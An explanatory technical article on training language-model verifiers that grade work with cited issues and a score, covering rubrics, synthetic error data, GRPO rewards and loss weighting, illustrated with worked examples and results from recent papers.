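# Training language models to grade work with a score and cited issues

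## What does a verifier that cites issues produce?

A verifier is a model that judges whether, or how well, a piece of work meets a standard. The work may be a mathematical proof, a computer program, an essay or another model's answer. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many candidate answers. They also use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

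Some verifiers output only a number. A generative verifier is a language model that writes its judgement as text, so it can also state what is wrong with the work and where. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one to grade mathematical proofs. It first summarises any issues it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

### One flawed solution, judged three ways

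Take the problem "Find all real numbers x such that x(x² − 1) = 3x", and this solution:

1. Expand the left side: x³ − x = 3x.
2. Add x to both sides: x³ = 4x.
3. Divide both sides by x: x² = 4.
4. Since 2² = 4, the number 2 satisfies this equation.
5. Therefore x = 2 is the only solution.

The equation has three solutions: −2, 0 and 2. Step 3 divides by zero when x = 0, and so loses that solution. Step 5 leaves out the case x = −2. Here are three judgements that a verifier might output:

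| Kind of judgement | Output |
|---|---|
| Bare score | Score: 0 |
| Vague critique with a score | The solution lacks rigour and is incomplete. Score: 0 |
| Cited issues with a score | Step 3: dividing by x is invalid when x = 0, and loses the solution x = 0. Step 5: the case x = −2 is missing. Score: 0 |

A critique is the whole text that a verifier writes about the work. A cited issue is a claimed problem with its location and a description, and sometimes a type and a severity. We call the problem "claimed" because a verifier can cite a sign error at step 2 just as fluently when there is none. The verdict is the overall decision. A bare score is a number or a yes/no verdict without any stated issue. In this example, the verdict is "invalid" and the score is the same each time. That score is right if losing two of the three solutions counts as a severe omission.

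The student could not fix the solution using the vague critique, even though the critique is not false. *EnGRICH* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions to a model that checks critiques. Under those instructions, a critique that calls a response "less detailed" does not cover the point that the response's multiplication result is wrong. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) says critiques should also be constructive, so that they explain the fix as well as being accurate (inventing nothing) and complete (missing nothing). The cited issues in the table are accurate and complete, but to make them constructive, the verifier would have to add something like "factor x³ − 4x instead of dividing". *RefCritic* (2025) found that critics fine-tuned by a common method typically located errors but often gave only vague advice on fixing them.

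Every score also depends on a rubric, the written criteria and score levels the verifier uses to grade. Shao and colleagues give the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if there are fatal errors or critical gaps. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of those decisions. A failed criterion such as "finds all solutions" gives more information than a 0 alone, though it does not identify a specific step.

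Off-the-shelf models do not yet apply a rubric the way experts do. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 224 exam answers by high-school students, with a step-by-step marking scheme, and asked for an analysis followed by a score. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. A second human grader matched the expert on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and was never off by that much. Stronger models have come out since, but asking these four for their reasons before the score was not enough to bring them near the human level.

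### Grading one solution or comparing two

Mao and colleagues had their models grade one solution at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. A pairwise verifier instead picks the better of two pieces of work. Comparing grades gives a preference, but the grades can't be recovered from that preference. Xie and colleagues note that a preference also doesn't show which aspects of an answer are right or wrong. If a rival solution to the example found 0 and 2 but missed −2, a pairwise verifier would favour it without indicating that both solutions are wrong.

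Models nevertheless judge better when they see two pieces of work together. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models rated their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs, and submitted the best-rated one. Rating in pairs raised the share of problems solved by up to 10%. When models rated solutions one at a time, they often rated plausible but wrong ones too high. In *MENLO* (2025), models used a five-point rubric to grade how native-like a response sounds, and grading side by side improved agreement with the reference grades by up to 12.4%. In both experiments the models still gave each item its own grade, so the gain seems to come from having something to compare with. A verifier can therefore compare solutions and still output a score and issues for each one.

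### Where the number comes from

Trained verifiers for mathematics go back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

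The labels had a known flaw, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. If the example had asked only for the largest solution, the same five steps would have given the correct answer, 2, and been labeled "correct" despite both errors.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a discriminative verifier, which gets its score from an added output layer. In its last step, a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and normally converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verifier's prediction and added two trainable parameters that scale and shift its logit. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole vocabulary layer with a small two-layer network that has a single output. Usually, a sigmoid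 function maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1, and training pushes that value towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

A discriminative verifier takes little computation, because it reads the solution once and writes nothing. Montgomery and colleagues calculated that checking 32 solutions with a generative verifier took nearly 76 times as much, though much of that gap comes from model size, since their generative verifier had 32 billion parameters and their discriminative one 1.5 billion. A discriminative verifier can also suggest where an error is. Cobbe and colleagues trained one that made a prediction after every token, and process reward models score each step. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) surveys these models. In the example, a process reward model might give steps 3 and 5 low scores, but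 the reader would still have to work out what was wrong with them.

A generative verifier can simply write its score, and a program then extracts the number from the text. This is less tidy than it sounds. One of the setups in *RMGAP* (2026) asks for an integer from 1 to 10 and records a 5 if three attempts yield nothing readable. The alternative is to read the probability that the model assigns to a particular token. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, ask "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and define the score as

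$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

where *x* is the problem, *y* the solution, *I* the question and *θ* the model's parameters. If the verifier first writes a critique *c*, the score depends on that too:

$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c, I)$$

Different critiques of the same solution lead to different probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues usually sample 32 critiques and average the probabilities. One of their examples is a word problem about streaming subscriptions that cost 10 dollars each, where the solution overlooks the word "each". A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier marked step 3 as incorrect, worked out the right price, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015. This is a single hand-picked example, and the report discusses their measurements later.

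For rubrics with more than two levels, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, take the average of all the score levels, weighted by their probabilities:

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_\theta(v_g \mid x, y)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $v_g$ is the token for level *g* and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose a verifier gives the example a 70% chance of scoring 0, a 25% chance of 0.5 and a 5% chance of 1. The written score would most likely be 0, while the weighted average is 0.175. The extra resolution helps rank solutions because, with ordinary written scores, 27% of the comparisons on a set of computer-terminal tasks ended in ties.

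The way a score is obtained from a model can matter more than the model's size. Xie and colleagues asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whether science answers met given criteria, and measured agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's written verdicts reached 0.443, and the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" reached 0.449. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.835, compared with 0.609 for written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the classifier was the only one of these methods trained on GPT-4o's labels. After fine-tuning on such labels, the small model's written verdicts rose to 0.708. An experiment that compares a discriminative verifier with a generative one that cites issues therefore changes both the text and the way the score is obtained.

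### Two ways to train a verifier

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. For a verifier, the input *x* is now the problem together with the solution, and the target *y* is the judgement that it should write, for instance the last row of the table above. Training minimises the next-token loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

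At each position *t*, the model receives the input and the correct tokens so far, and the loss is large when the model gives the next correct token a low probability. A person or another model must have written the judgement first.

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to reward the judgements that the verifier writes itself. Much of the work on verifiers uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each input, the model samples a group of *G* outputs, and each output *i* receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage:

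$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token of an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. (The full method also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalises drift from a reference model.)

Suppose a verifier judges the example four times. Each judgment receives the reward that Shao and colleagues use for scores, 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's score, which is 0 in this example.

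| Cited issues | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors at steps 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Invented sign error at step 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Real error at step 3 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | −1.51 |

The reward reinforces the invented error as much as the two real ones, and it makes the output that cited one real error less likely. This is a score-only reward, which depends on the score or verdict and not on the issues.

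If all four scores had been 0, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update is proportional to *σ*, so it is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous. By their formula, if a verifier gets a yes/no verdict right 90% of the time, a group of eight will be unanimous in about 43% of cases. Of the two GRPO variants, Dr. GRPO does not divide by *σ* and DAPO discards groups in which *σ* is zero, but neither can get a training signal from a unanimous group, even if its cited issues differ in quality. An issue reward, which depends wholly or partly on whether the cited issues are correct, could provide that signal.

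### Two questions to keep apart

Does writing issues before the score improve the verifier's scoring? Does rewarding correct issues during training improve its scoring or the issues it cites?

Working through a solution step by step might improve a verifier's score even if some of the issues it cites are wrong. Rewarding correct issues might also make the issues more accurate without changing the scores. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3-mini gave verdicts with competitive accuracy, but its reasons agreed poorly with those of human judges. A verifier choosing between two verdicts can be right half the time by luck. When a model solves a mathematics problem, invalid reasoning rarely leads to the right answer because there are so many possible answers, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026).

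The questions also call for different experiments. To test whether writing issues helps, researchers can compare two verifiers that have the same base model, training examples and method of reading off the score, but only one of which writes issues first. To test whether rewarding correct issues helps, they can compare two verifiers that both write issues and differ only in their reward. One could get a score-only reward, like the judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which writes out its reasoning but is rewarded for picking the response that the preference data favour. The other would also get a reward for its issues, which requires a way to check them, such as a list that human experts have marked (the reference issues) or a meta-verifier, a further model that judges the critique instead of the original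 work.

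## How is a model fine-tuned to report errors and score from them?

Having experts mark every error in a piece of work is slow and expensive, so developers have used large language models to write the example judgements for supervised fine-tuning. Developers usually fix a format in advance, such as a list of errors with a severity for each, so that a program can compute the score from the list.

The format comes from translation evaluation. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, a professional marks each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score.

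### Error reports written by GPT-4

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained a model to write such reports without any human ratings. They collected 10,000 correct sentences from 100 subject areas using GPT-4. For each sentence, they specified the number of errors to add and the type and severity of each. GPT-4 then wrote a version with those errors and stated where each one was and why it was wrong. It also paraphrased the original sentence to serve as the reference translation, so that the model could not find errors just by looking for words that differ.

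The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the resulting data. The input was the reference and the flawed version, and the target was the report, which gives the type, location, severity and explanation of each error. The report contains no score, so a program calculates one by deducting 5 points for each major error and 1 point for each minor one. The model cites at most five errors per sentence, so scores range from −25 to 0.

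One of the training examples is a sentence about writing for educational publications. The writer has to balance "providing enough detail to be useful" against "overwhelming the reader with too much information". The researchers ordered two major errors, and GPT-4 supplied these:

| Location in the flawed version | Type | Severity | Explanation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "giving enough examples" | Adds information | Major | The original is about detail, not examples | −5 |
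| "making the reader bored with too many details" | Grammar | Major | The original says overwhelmed, not bored | −5 |

The score is −10. If the fine-tuned model missed the second error, the score would be −5. If it found both but called the first minor, the score would be −6. If it reported both correctly but also invented a minor error, the score would be −11.

The example also shows the risk of choosing error labels before generating the errors. The researchers asked for a grammar error, but "making the reader bored" is grammatical, and GPT-4's explanation is about meaning. A model trained on this report learns to label a change of meaning as a grammar error. The wrong label doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the number and severity of the errors.

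Xu and colleagues tested the scores against professional ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, using the Kendall correlation. This measures how consistently two sets of scores put pairs of items in the same order, and it is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for unrelated scores. InstructScore reached 0.403, compared with 0.382 for GPT-4 prompted to give a score directly and 0.428 for COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings. This was a strong result in 2023 for a model trained without human ratings.

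The reports were less reliable on the output of real translation systems. In one case the model cited an error at "whole family loves reading", a phrase that appears in the reference but not in the translation. The researchers therefore sampled several reports for each real translation, had GPT-4 check every field, and fine-tuned the model again on the reports with the most correct fields. Three human raters then found that the share of correct fields had risen from 77.8% to 89.4% and that invented errors had fallen by more than half. The Kendall correlation of the scores barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.403. One possible reason is that the model had been inventing errors about equally often in good and bad translations, which would lower all their scores alike and leave the ranking intact.

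*TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to six kinds of task, including summarisation and mathematics, and removed the need for a reference at grading time. Each error in a TIGERScore report has a location, an aspect such as accuracy or coherence, an explanation with a suggested fix, and a penalty between 0.5 and 5 points. The score is minus the sum of the penalties. More than half of the 42,484 training examples were outputs of real systems, which GPT-4 analysed with access to the correct answer. In the others, GPT-4 inserted the errors. Because the fine-tuned model would not see the correct answer, the researchers discarded explanations that relied on it.

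The 13-billion-parameter version reached an average Kendall correlation of 0.337 over seven tasks, compared with 0.364 for GPT-4 prompted directly. On mathematics it reached only 0.216, compared with 0.466 for GPT-4. Human experts found no mistakes in 64.3% of the errors it cited.

Jiang and colleagues also had the model grade the reference answers, which they assumed contain no errors. The model gave a perfect score to 94.5% of the long answers to questions, but to only 25.3% of the mathematics solutions and 21.0% of the translations. The deductions for translations were mostly small and may reflect differences of opinion about wording. Whether a mathematics solution is correct is not a matter of opinion, so the errors the model reported in those solutions did not exist.

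### Planting errors at known places

*ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier for cultural accuracy, which reads an instruction and a response and reports errors about customs, values or traditions. The training set contains no naturally occurring errors.

The researchers began with nine existing benchmarks whose answers people had checked in some way. These include quiz questions about everyday life in different countries, descriptions of etiquette and results of opinion surveys. The researchers turned each item into an instruction and a response, using 50 phrasings of the templates. They treated these items as correct and paired each with an empty error report. Such examples make up about 18,800 of the roughly 39,000 in total. A model trained only on flawed responses would have no examples of when to return an empty report.

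In another 12,200 examples, one of the benchmark's wrong options replaces the correct answer. One response names Christmas as the most important family holiday in China, instead of the benchmark's answer, Lunar New Year. Each example's report labels the error as major and includes a templated explanation that states the correct answer.

Where a benchmark had no wrong options, the researchers had a large model, Qwen3.5-122B, edit errors into the text, using one prompt for minor errors and another for major ones. The model had to change the existing text rather than just append to it, and it also wrote the error type and an explanation. This produced 8,300 more examples. In one, the response contains the claim that Bangla and Urdu were nearly the same language until the 14th century.

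A program then compared each edited text with the original, word by word, and recorded every difference as an error with its position. This gives exact locations automatically, but it counts edits rather than mistakes. If correcting one false claim requires changes in two places, the program records two errors. It also marks words that were changed for no reason.

The finished report is in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It gives the number of errors and the type, severity, location and explanation of each. Leiter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (14 billion) to write it. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training Gemma for one pass through the data took about 80 minutes on two GPUs.

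ExCAM's score uses the same severities as InstructScore, with an addition for reports that list no errors:

$$s = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sev}_i & \text{if the report lists errors} \\ p(R) & \text{if it lists none} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{sev}_i$ is −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, and $p(R)$ is the probability that the model assigned to the report it wrote, adjusted for length. A response with one major and two minor errors scores −7. A response without any cited errors scores between 0 and 1, with a higher score when the model was more confident in its empty report. The second line of the formula breaks ties between responses that would otherwise all score 0. However, these responses have no cited errors to explain why their scores differ, and adding the tie-breaker to Phi-4, the best of the untrained models, slightly lowered its accuracy.

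On a test set with equal numbers of clean and flawed responses, the fine-tuned Gemma model correctly said whether there was an error in about 80% of cases, compared with 66% for the same model without fine-tuning and 68% for Phi-4. Fine-tuning also doubled the Kendall correlation between the model's scores and the scores computed from the planted errors, from 0.284 to 0.569. In a smaller comparison, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than GPT-5 on six of the nine benchmarks.

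The researchers built the test set the same way as the training set, which favours the fine-tuned model. To check how far the skill carries over, they retrained the model nine times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. It still significantly outperformed the untrained model on six of the nine held-out benchmarks. On a benchmark about recognising irony, it did no better than chance.

The verifier was better at detecting errors than at stating the correct answer, even for errors as simple as a wrong quiz answer. Among the examples built from wrong options, the Gemma version flagged 72% of the flawed responses and left 87% of the clean ones unflagged. But its explanation contained the exact correct answer for only 48% of the flawed responses it flagged.

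### How planted errors differ from natural ones

When developers plant errors, they know the right report for every example and can decide how often each kind of error occurs. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses 20,000 logic derivations with corrupted steps. Some of these steps are false, and others may be true but do not follow from what came before. The templates that generated the errors would have produced some types far more often than others, so the researchers evened out the mix. In natural data, a rare type of error might appear too seldom for a model to learn it.

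Severity is harder to control. Four annotators checked 100 of the errors that Qwen had written for ExCAM, and nearly all were real. Three people judged 80 of the examples, and no more than one of them judged any example to be free of cultural errors. But a majority accepted the "minor" label in only 51.7% of cases, compared with 95% for "major", so an error that deserves −5 often enters the training data as −1. The word-by-word comparison may also mark words that aren't part of an error. All three annotators agreed that an error was present in 93.8% of the 80 examples, but they agreed that every marked word belonged to an error in only 61.2%.

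A planted error also sits in an otherwise correct text, while a natural error often affects what follows it. In the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x, the division by x at step 3 makes the final answer incomplete. Someone who planted that division in a correct solution would have to rewrite the later steps to match. Otherwise the verifier could find the error by looking for where the solution stops making sense, which does not help with a solution that is wrong but consistent.

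The assumption that the original texts are free of errors can also fail. For the opinion surveys, Leiter and colleagues treated the most common answer in a country as correct. In one example, a simulated Malaysian's answer of "Not well at all" counts as an error because most people answered "Not too well". A verifier trained on this data learns to mark minority opinions as mistakes.

To compare natural errors with planted ones, Jiang and colleagues trained TIGERScore on real outputs only, on synthetic errors only, and on both. Training on both gave an average correlation with human ratings about 20% higher than real outputs alone and 31% higher than synthetic errors alone. The mixed set was also the largest, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

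Training can fail even when planted errors closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors in multiplication problems and compared them with the model's own calculation errors in 100 solutions. Nearly all of the model's errors also appeared among the planted ones, but training on the planted errors did not make the model correct itself. This result does not carry over directly to grading, because correcting one's own work while writing it is a different task from grading finished work. Still, it is a reason not to judge a training set only by the types of error it covers.

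One alternative is to pay experts to annotate natural errors. Another is to start with steps that people have already labelled right or wrong and have a model write explanations that match the labels. InstructScore's second round of training was a cheaper compromise that used natural errors but had GPT-4 choose among the model's reports.

### Grading criterion by criterion

Error reports are poor at catching omissions, because missing content has no location in the text. A rubric with a separate criterion for each required point checks for omissions directly. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Search-Gen-V, a verifier that uses such a rubric to grade the long answers models write after searching the web.

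The criteria are facts that a good answer should contain. To find them, a language model searches a collection of web pages for passages relevant to the question, rewrites the query using what it has found, and searches again until it finds nothing new. It then extracts individual facts from the passages, merges duplicates, and labels each fact "vital" or "okay". This takes one to two hours per question.

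The researchers cut each answer into blocks of one paragraph. For every block and every fact, the verifier chooses one of three labels: the block supports the fact, partially supports it, or does not support it. A program then keeps the best label that each fact received in any block, a step known as max-pooling, and computes a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i V_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a vital fact and 0.5 for an okay one. The value $V_i$ is 1 for support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Suppose a two-paragraph answer explains what causes the tides:

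| Required fact | Weight | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon's gravity raises tides | 1 | Support | No support | 1 |
| The Sun's gravity also contributes | 1 | No support | Partial support | 0.5 |
| Tides are largest at new and full moon | 0.5 | No support | Support | 1 |

The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.8, and the table shows that the answer lost points for an incomplete account of the Sun's role. Grading paragraph by paragraph lets a small model handle answers of any length, but if half of a fact is in one paragraph and half in another, the pooled label is still only partial support. The score also would not change if paragraph 2 contradicted what paragraph 1 says about the Moon, or if the answer made false statements about matters the rubric leaves out. Criteria of this kind therefore work well for finding omissions, but error reports are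 better for finding mistakes.

Ma and colleagues used distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, the teacher, instead of on labels from people. They considered two teachers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and had experts review the cases where the two disagreed. The experts preferred Gemini's label 281 times and Qwen's 225 times, with 31 ties. Gemini was the better teacher, but it clearly made errors too.

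Most paragraphs contain nothing about most of the required facts, so 84.7% of the labels were "not support", and a verifier that always gave this label would have been right most of the time. The researchers drew new combinations of facts for each paragraph until the label's share fell to 49.3%. They also measured performance with the macro-averaged F1 score. For each label, F1 combines how often the verifier is right when it gives that label with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. The macro average counts the three labels equally, however rare they are.

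The model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's labels and reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with 70% of the reward given for matching the teacher's labels and the rest for using the right format. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.70. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. These scores measure agreement with Gemini, so any quirks in how Gemini interprets a criterion count as correct. On long research reports, which differ more from the training data, the smaller model's F1 was 0.57.

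### Criteria that overlap or go too far

A weighted average is reliable only if its criteria are good. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines how criteria go wrong. The paper's verifier grades AI agents that carry out tasks on websites by comparing what an agent did and said with screenshots of each step. It uses GPT-5.2 with prompts and no fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned verifier would face the same problems because flawed criteria produce flawed training labels.

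When a language model writes the rubric, it often adds requirements that are not part of the task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The first rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with 5 of 9 points, but without those three criteria it passed with 5 of 6.

Other criteria overlap, so an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake when the right answer was Kirkpatrick. If the rubric has one criterion for identifying the person and another for reporting his net worth, a strict grader deducts points under both. Rosset and colleagues instead grade each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given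 the information it had at that point. The agent lost points for choosing the wrong singer, but not for looking up that singer's net worth.

Error reports can count mistakes twice in the same way. In the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x, a verifier could cite the lost root x = 0 both at step 3 and in the final answer. A severity-weighted sum would then deduct 10 points instead of 5.

Rosset and colleagues also changed the verifier so that the model writes the rubric before seeing what the agent did, because a model that writes the rubric and grades at the same time tends to choose criteria that fit the agent's behaviour. Some criteria apply only under a condition. For example, a task may be to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are no organic ones. The program excludes the criterion that doesn't apply from both the points earned and the points available.

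The researchers measured agreement with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Over 32 rounds of development, kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. They attribute roughly half of the gain to better rubrics, though this estimate is informal because they changed many things along the way. On a separate set of 106 tasks, kappa was 0.58, about the same as between two human annotators.

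### Computing the score or writing it separately

In InstructScore, TIGERScore and ExCAM, a program computes the score. Shao and colleagues' proof verifier instead writes its own score after summarizing the issues. The score and the list of errors can also come from different models. For a 2025 competition in evaluating translations, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Gemma 3 to output a number and another to list errors with their severities and categories (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). *xCOMET* (2023) uses a single model to predict a score for the sentence and mark the errors, and a second score is calculated from the marked errors.

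A score computed from the cited issues cannot contradict them, and anyone who disagrees with an issue can remove it and recompute the score. A score the model writes separately may not be based on the issues it cites. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a German translation of "Things became complicated" that uses the wrong verb, "bekamen" instead of "wurden". A metric gives it 0.8 out of 1. A translator would readily believe that the wrong verb accounts for the missing 0.2, but the metric might have based its score on the length of the words, in which case the explanation is plausible but not faithful. When the score is computed, the issues are by definition the reason for it, although why the model cited them can still be unclear.

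The drawback is that every mistake in the report directly affects the score. Suppose one translation is flawless and another has a single major error. If the verifier invents a major error in the first and misses the one in the second, they score −5 and 0, so the worse translation gets the higher score. A separately written score depends on the work itself as well as on the critique, so it could favour the better translation even when the cited issues are wrong. But it could also fail to reflect a real error that the verifier has just described.

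Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adding up penalties is also a problem because a long answer has room for many small errors, while a short answer that is completely wrong may contain only one. Five minor errors then lower the score as much as one major error, whatever the grader thinks of the work as a whole.

A program can also compute the score without adding. For example, Shao and colleagues' rubric for proofs could become a rule that gives 0 if there is any fatal error, 0.5 if there are only minor ones, and 1 if there are none. The flawed solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x would then score 0 whether the verifier found one of its fatal errors or both. Under this rule, missing an error doesn't change the score if the verifier finds another that is at least as serious, and neither does counting an error twice. But a single invented fatal error in a correct proof lowers the score from 1 to 0.

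Some verdicts do not follow from the criteria. If a website demands a login that the agent does not have, the agent may do everything right and still leave the user without a booking. Rosset and colleagues therefore compute a score for how well the agent worked, and have the model decide separately whether the user got what they wanted. They also let an AI coding agent look for improvements to the finished system. The most effective change it found was to show the model the computed score before the verdict and, if the score is 95% or higher, require it to name a specific critical problem before declaring a failure. The size of the gain is uncertain because repeated runs with identical prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

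## How can one training loss cover both critique and score?

The simplest way to train a verifier to write a critique and then a score is to treat the two as one text and use the ordinary next-token loss. But that loss counts every token equally. If a report has 300 critique tokens *c* and one score token *s*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{300} \log p_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(s \mid x, c)$$

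and the score supplies one of its 301 terms. Suppose the verifier gives the correct score a probability of 50%. Raising this to 90% lowers the loss by 0.59. Lowering the loss on each critique token by just 0.002 has the same effect, and the verifier might manage that by picking up a few of its teacher's stock phrases.

Real training data can be about this lopsided. *DICE* (2025) reports that one set of worked mathematics solutions had about 25 formatting tokens and 135 reasoning tokens for every answer token, and that models trained on them didn't learn the format and the answer well enough. Computing the score from the cited issues, as InstructScore does, leaves a similar imbalance, because the choice between "major" and "minor" changes the score by 4 points but takes up only about one token of a long report.

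### Giving the score more weight

One remedy is to average the loss over the critique and over the score separately, and then weight the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} \ell_t \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \ell_t$$

*C* and *S* are the sets of critique tokens and score tokens, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token *t*. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses this formula for reasoning and final answers, and found that λ = 0.5 was a stable setting. With λ = 0.5, the score token in the example above would count 300 times as much as any one critique token.

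The output can have more than two parts. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model to decide whether a user's prompt is safe. The model argues for a harmless and a harmful reading of the prompt, weighs them, and gives a label. If the prompt is unsafe, it also quotes the phrases that make it so, which are much like cited issues. The researchers averaged the loss separately over the reasoning, the label, the quoted phrases and the fixed formatting, so a long argument could no longer outweigh the label or the quoted phrases. They chose the weight of each part by intuition and found that the exact values mattered little. They say most of the benefit comes from the separate averaging.

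Other methods change the loss weights during training. *ToxiFrench* (2025), which trains models to detect toxic comments in French, gradually raises the weight on the final label. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) also uses a schedule, and it counts the marker that ends the reasoning as part of the answer so that the model learns to stop reasoning.

*CriticGen* (2026) uses a single next-token loss, without reweighting, over a score, a reason, a suggested revision and a rewritten answer. It filters the labels instead, keeping a score only when several teacher models agree on it. The score comes first in the output, so the written reason cannot influence it.

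Extra weight does not fix another weakness of the next-token loss, which is that it ignores how far off a wrong score is. Suppose the true score is 1 out of 5. One verifier gives 1 a probability of 60% and 2 a probability of 40%. Another gives 1 the same 60% but puts the other 40% on 5. The loss on the score token is 0.51 for both. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, therefore added the squared error of the probability-weighted average score:

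$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\left(\sum_{g=1}^{5} g\,p_\theta(g \mid x, c) - s\right)^2 - \log p_\theta(c, s \mid x)$$

The weighted averages in the example are 1.4 and 2.6, so the squared errors are 0.16 and 2.56.

Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 100,000 responses with critiques and scores from GPT-4. On four test sets, they measured the Pearson correlation (1 is a perfect linear relationship) between the model's scores and the reference scores. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.557 and TRACT reached 0.650. Most of the gain may come from how the score is computed from the model's output. When they trained on the model's own critiques with the ordinary loss, the correlation was 0.521 for the written score and 0.617 for the weighted average. Adding the squared error to the loss raised it from 0.617 to 0.650. Most values of λ between 0.2 and 10 beat ordinary fine-tuning.

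### A separate output layer for the score

A developer can add an output layer that produces the score as a number, as in a discriminative verifier, and give it its own loss, instead of reading the score from a token. This was an attractive compromise in 2024 because generative verifiers had often scored lower than discriminative ones on benchmarks. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes that gap to text being harder to generate than to classify.

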